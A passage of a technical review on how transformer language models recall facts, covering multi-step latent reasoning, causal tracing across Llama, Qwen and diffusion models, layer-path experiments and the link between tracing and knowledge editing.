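| No written steps, facts in the MLPs | k | k + log N + log R | N·R |
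| No written steps, all answers in the subject's vector | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Written steps | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

In the first design, each layer has a complete lookup table and carries out one step. A model that answers k-step questions therefore stores each fact k times, much as the toy circuit of Wang and colleagues keeps a second copy for the second step. In the second design, the subject's vector contains the answer to every possible chain of relations, and each layer discards the answers that don't fit the next relation. With 16 relations, the vector must hold 256 answers per subject for two steps and 65,536 for four.

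Writing out the steps avoids both problems. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the next prediction starts from the embedding of that name, which contains Lennon's own attributes. The vector needs room for only 16 answers, and the same layer can perform every step.

They also proved a lower limit for models that don't write the steps. If each token's embedding holds D bits, the attention and MLP weights need at least this many bits:

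max{(R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − ND, p[Rᵏ(log₂ N − 1) − D]} − RD

Here p is N/(2R²ᵏ), rounded down. The first term is the number of bits needed to tell apart all possible sets of facts, minus the number the embeddings can hold. The second is the same difference for p subjects whose chains of answers don't overlap. When the embeddings are small, the weights have to hold the remaining bits.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer models with 2,048 subjects, 256 dimensions, up to 16 relations and up to four steps. With written steps and learned embeddings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every setting. Without written steps, it fell sharply as the numbers of steps and relations grew. With frozen embeddings, the models failed in nearly all settings, even with written steps.

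The training results confirm that one layer is enough when the model writes its steps, but they don't confirm what a model needs when it leaves them out. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failures to vectors that are too small, but the models also had only one layer, while both designs without written steps use k layers. The lower limit can't explain the failures either, because for these sizes the formula gives a negative number even if each dimension holds just one bit.

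Recent pretrained models also do poorly on long chains of facts without written steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off, on questions that combined facts they could recall separately. They correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps. The models can evidently chain facts given in the prompt, so most of the difficulty is in recalling them from the weights.

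Scores on two-step questions vary widely between models. In January 2026, Redwood Research reported 60 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 31 percent for Claude Opus 4, again without written steps. Neither this evaluation nor *ImplicitHop* tests whether MLP width or vector size limits performance.

### Shortcuts from question to answer

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking two steps. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in real text, so a model could link them without recalling John Lennon. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model still answered correctly with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This filter can miss cases where the training text stated the whole chain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues used a stricter rule in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without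 Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

Pretrained models may use both routes. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) contrasts a compositional route with a direct one, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite it as evidence that models sometimes answer without representing the bridge. Wang and colleagues' toy model also began by memorising whole questions, but the researchers had withheld other combinations of the same facts, so they could tell when the model started to chain facts together.

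Invented facts allow similar control in a pretrained model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to chain two invented facts but could succeed with one invented and one real fact. The toy account predicts this if the real fact came second and fine-tuning never used the invented facts as second steps. In that case, the models may have learned from ordinary text to use the real fact as a second step.

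Several pretrained models carry out the two steps in the same order as the toy models, and experiments on Gemma and Qwen provide causal evidence for this. The claim that upper layers lack facts never used as second steps has only indirect support. To test it, researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on two groups of invented facts, using only one group as second steps. If the toy account is right, the model should fail when a fact from the other group comes second, and patching should show that its upper layers can retrieve only the facts used as second steps in fine-tuning.

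## Several layers and several routes in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and other recent models

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, early and middle MLPs supply most facts about a subject. If newer models work differently, a finding from a toy model that matches only those two generalizes to few pretrained models. Researchers have since repeated the main experiments on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

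### Attention and MLPs in 17 models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports three experiments on 17 models, using 100 CounterFact facts that the models complete correctly. All three measure what attention and the MLPs contribute at the last subject token:

- Restoration is ordinary causal tracing, applied separately to the outputs of attention and of the MLPs.
- Severing repeats Meng and colleagues' freezing test, in which attention or MLP outputs stay at their corrupted values after a restoration.
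- Knockout sets attention or MLP outputs to zero in five neighbouring layers and measures the share of top-ranked tokens related to the subject. This is the attributes rate of Geva and colleagues, except that close synonyms also count.

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoration had its largest effects in the early MLPs, as in the original studies. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention also had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. Knockout results were similar. Blocking early attention removed many of the related words in the two Qwen-based models, while the large losses in the other two came from blocking early MLPs. The paper concludes that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do in Qwen-based models.

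The severing results don't fit this conclusion. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention layer severed | MLP layer severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

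By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does, and depends less on attention than GPT-2 XL does. The researchers attribute the small losses to the method, because information can travel around a severed attention layer by other routes. That may be right, but the knockout test they prefer counts related words and doesn't check whether the model still gives the right answer. The results support the weaker claim that early attention contributes alongside the MLPs in Qwen-based models, which is how the paper's appendix describes the restoration results for the whole Qwen family.

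The differences between model families aren't clear-cut either. Early attention also matters in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it in LLaMA-3.2-3B removes many related words. One of the larger Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

To test whether early attention matters only because it gathers the tokens of a name, the researchers repeated the tracing with 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens. The difference between the families remained. The noise affects only the subject, so with a one-token subject, the clean and corrupted attention outputs at that position can differ only because of the subject's own vector. A head could carry this information by attending to the subject's own position and transforming the vector there, which is how Nichani and colleagues' attention-only design stores facts. But a head could also copy the subject's identity, and restoring its output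 would help in either case.

When the subject was a single token, the token right after it also became more important in every model. The researchers suggest that a short name leaves too few positions for information to accumulate, so the model uses the next token as well. Most toy models have one-token subjects, which is a reason to be careful when comparing their token positions with those in pretrained models.

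### Possible causes of the difference

In the one-layer experiments of Nichani and colleagues, models could make up for a small MLP with more attention parameters, but the comparison gives no evidence that pretrained models with narrow MLPs store more in attention. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have MLPs of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 hidden units), yet the paper places recall mainly in early MLPs in the LLaMA model and in early attention in the Qwen model. The number of heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size didn't explain the difference either.

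The DeepSeek models are existing Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further. They mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from, so the pattern seems to form during pretraining. However, Qwen and LLaMA models differ in their training data as well as their design, so the cause may not be architectural.

### The same early site in masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model, unlike the models in that comparison, starts with a row of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps, and each position can draw on text to its left and right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models with autoregressive models of similar size, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream's training began from Qwen2.5's weights.

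From a pool of 1,209 facts, they ran causal tracing on those that each model got right. For the diffusion models, they appended eight mask tokens to the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. In all four models, the early to middle MLPs at the last subject token had a strong effect. Qwen2.5 and Dream also showed a smaller effect from early attention.

Restoration at this site recovered much less of the lost probability in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, than in LLaMA and Qwen. Park and Jo divided each model's facts into three groups by the model's confidence. Peak recovery across the groups was 65 to 86 percent for LLaMA and 69 to 77 percent for Qwen, but 17 to 31 percent for LLaDA and 34 to 53 percent for Dream. The gap remained when they compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with equal confidence. They conclude that recall in diffusion models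 involves more layers and positions.

The last subject token's role in LLaDA is surprising because every position has access to the whole prompt. Something other than limited access must make the end of the name a convenient place to process the subject. The vector at that token can also contain information about the relation, so the early MLPs could look up only the requested fact, as in a one-layer toy model, instead of adding many attributes for later selection. Causal tracing would give the same result in both cases.

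Park and Jo also traced three more pairs of models. In five of these six models, the effect was strongest at the last subject token. In the sixth, a small diffusion model derived from GPT-2 medium, it peaked at the first token of the name.

Both comparisons found effects from early MLPs and early attention in Qwen2.5, but they differ on which matters more. The severing results favour Park and Jo's view that attention is secondary. However, Park and Jo knocked out MLPs only in the two diffusion models, so their ranking for Qwen2.5 comes from restoration. A direct test would set attention and MLP outputs to zero separately in the same Qwen model and measure the probability of the right answer each time.

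### The layers that one fact needs

Averages over many facts can hide how a model recalls each one. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall individual facts. It uses 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model predicts correctly.

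The method has two operations, both of which change only the vectors at the subject's tokens. *Locking* a layer copies the subject's vectors after that layer into all higher layers, so the subject gets no further processing. *Isolating* a set of layers passes the subject's original embeddings through those layers only, while the skipped layers receive vectors from a prompt about another subject. If the model still gives the right answer, it didn't need the skipped layers to process the correct subject.

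For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer is "German", and the contrasting prompt asks about Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English". In the paper's illustration, the search goes as follows:

1. Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which locking still gives "German". The subject needs no processing above it.
2. The researchers look for the highest layer that can take Merkel's embeddings directly. If they insert them at layer 5, the model answers "English". At layer 4, it answers "German", so layer 4 is the first layer in the set.
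3. They take the output of layer 4 and again skip as many layers as possible, which brings them to layer 8.
4. The search continues in this way until locking the latest output gives "German", or until it reaches layer 9.

Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set a minimal path, meaning none of its layers can be removed without losing the answer. A shorter path might still exist, because the search always takes the longest jump available and doesn't try every combination.

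| Average over prompts, unless stated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Share of paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Share of prompts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
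| Length of the alternative path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most facts thus need several layers, and the processing of the subject usually ends early. This agrees with the work on Pythia 2.8B, where an athlete's sport became readable over several early layers. The paper also stresses that the layers are often not adjacent, but this is much more common in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.1. Two thirds of Llama 3.1's paths skip no layers, so its typical path is the first few layers in order.

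The paper says that the attribute is fully available once the path ends. Locking alone doesn't establish this, because it stops processing only at the subject's tokens, and the layers above still work normally at every other position. The locked vector might contain "German", or it might only identify Angela Merkel clearly enough for later layers to look up her language at the end of the prompt.

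Hochman and colleagues provide some evidence against the second possibility. Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes, here to test whether the vectors along a path could produce the subject's full name. This worked for at least one layer in only 13 percent of Llama's paths and 9 percent of Qwen's. The models can evidently recall a fact even when this method can't recover the subject's name from the path. But the vectors could still identify the subject in a form that Patchscopes doesn't reveal.

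The final vector often isn't enough by itself. When the researchers supplied it to the higher layers but gave all the lower layers vectors for the contrasting subject, Llama failed in 45 percent of cases and Qwen in 56 percent. In these cases, later positions must also need information from earlier stages of the subject's processing. In a separate test, 50 percent of Llama's paths and 64 percent of Qwen's needed at least one of their layers to pass correct information from the subject to later tokens.

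About 15 percent of paths needed this transfer in the first layer. Hochman and colleagues found this unexpected, since the attribute presumably hasn't been computed by then. These models may therefore send information about who the subject is to later positions and combine it with the relation there. That would be closer to the merged lookup in a one-layer toy model than to extraction from a fully enriched vector. However, the experiment doesn't identify what the first layer sends.

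However, causal evidence also supports the later extraction step. When the researchers completed a path and then replaced the subject's vectors in all higher layers with those for the contrasting subject, the right answer disappeared in over 99 percent of cases. Later positions therefore still depend on the subject's vector after the path has ended.

### An alternative path through deeper layers

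The researchers found the alternative paths in the table by removing the rule that a path must end at the layer found by locking, which let the search skip further at each step. For about four in five prompts, the search found another set of layers that gave the right answer. These paths made much longer jumps and ended near the middle of the model.

Joining the beginning of a fact's first path to the end of its alternative path worked in at least one combination for 35 percent of prompts in Llama and 33 percent in Qwen. Different groups of layers can therefore do some of the same work, and one layer in the first path may correspond to several in the alternative path.

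The depth at which an alternative path ends depends on what fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues filled them with the latest vector from the path instead of vectors for another subject, the alternative paths ended about three or four layers deeper, at layer 17.7 on average in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. The number of layers needed hardly changed, and neither did the depth of the first paths. The researchers suggest that conflicting information about another subject forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

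All of this evidence is causal, but it shows what the layers can do under intervention. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the deeper layers this way on an ordinary prompt, in which case the alternative path is a capacity left over from training. If the model does use them this way, removing one component at a time will underestimate what the others contribute, much as it does when attention heads have backups.

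The alternative paths also don't show whether upper layers can supply the second fact in a two-step question. These paths start from the subject's original embedding, and most end before the last third of the model. The second lookup has to start from an internal vector for the bridge entity, often deeper in the model.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

If a fact depended on one layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. The researchers traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine layers, and compared how well the edit worked at each layer with how strong the tracing effect was there.

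The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well when the tracing effect was stronger, with a correlation of −0.13.

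One reason may be that nearly every edit succeeded. ROME averaged above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But the researchers reached the same conclusion with other measures, including whether the edit also worked on paraphrases. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, tasks for which knowing the location should help. Across all the edit types and editing methods they tested, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

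Hochman and colleagues suggest that because recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step the model needs, even if the weights at that step don't store the fact. They ran no editing experiments to test this. Their explanation also doesn't easily explain why edits worked as late as layer 25 of GPT-J, unless the necessary steps continue into much later layers there than in Llama 3.1, where processing of the subject usually ends by about layer 5.

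*Does Localization Inform Editing?* offers the simpler explanation that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Later positions still read the subject's vector long after its own processing has ended, so an edit at almost any depth before that reading could change the answer by changing the vector. On this view, the old fact may remain in the weights after a successful edit.

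A case from GPT-2 XL fits this explanation. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for examining edits, describes an edit at layer 17 that changed the model's answer for Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa among the ten top-ranked tokens appeared at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The new answer evidently develops differently from the old one, though this is only one fact.

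Tracing can still be a useful guide, on average, to which layers to edit. Park and Jo compared the average tracing effect in each layer with the average editing success there. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits continued to work well in layers with weak tracing effects. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict the GPT-J result, because a correlation between averages can't be used to identify the best layer for a particular fact.

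### How rewording moves the traced layer

The traced layer can also change when the fact stays the same. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts with the answer "Paris" in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

For the Space Needle, rewording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These few examples come from a demonstration of the tool, and the researchers note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The results are consistent with the broad range of layers in the earlier tracing studies, but they give another reason not to treat the peak as the place where the fact is stored.

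The last two prompts in the table both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the uncorrupted vectors and MLP outputs at those tokens are identical, but the traced layer differs by four. This difference could come from how later positions use the subject's information or from the random noise used in tracing, but not from where the weights store the fact.

### What a one-layer toy model leaves out

A one-layer toy model can't build up an answer over several layers, and it has no deeper layers that could take over. Its theory therefore can't predict how many layers a fact needs or explain why a second set of layers might also work. It also can't predict whether early attention or early MLPs will store the facts in a deep model.

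Studies of deeper synthetic models have addressed parts of this. Patching showed how the 8-layer model of Wang, Yue and colleagues splits the steps of two-step questions across its layers. The model may store some facts twice, but it uses each copy for a different step, so the second copy is not the kind of backup that the alternative paths suggest.

Muşat's 12-layer models solved the same kind of lookup with partly different circuits, although that task involved copying from the prompt. Differences between pretrained models might likewise come from training rather than architecture. To test this more cleanly than by comparing Qwen with Llama, researchers could train both architectures on the same synthetic biographies, from several random starting points, and measure what early attention and MLPs contribute in each.

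Researchers could use the same models to study how alternative paths develop. They could apply the lock and isolate operations to training checkpoints to see whether the deeper path appears together with the first or only later. They could also vary how often each person appears in the biographies to test whether facts that are repeated more often acquire more paths.
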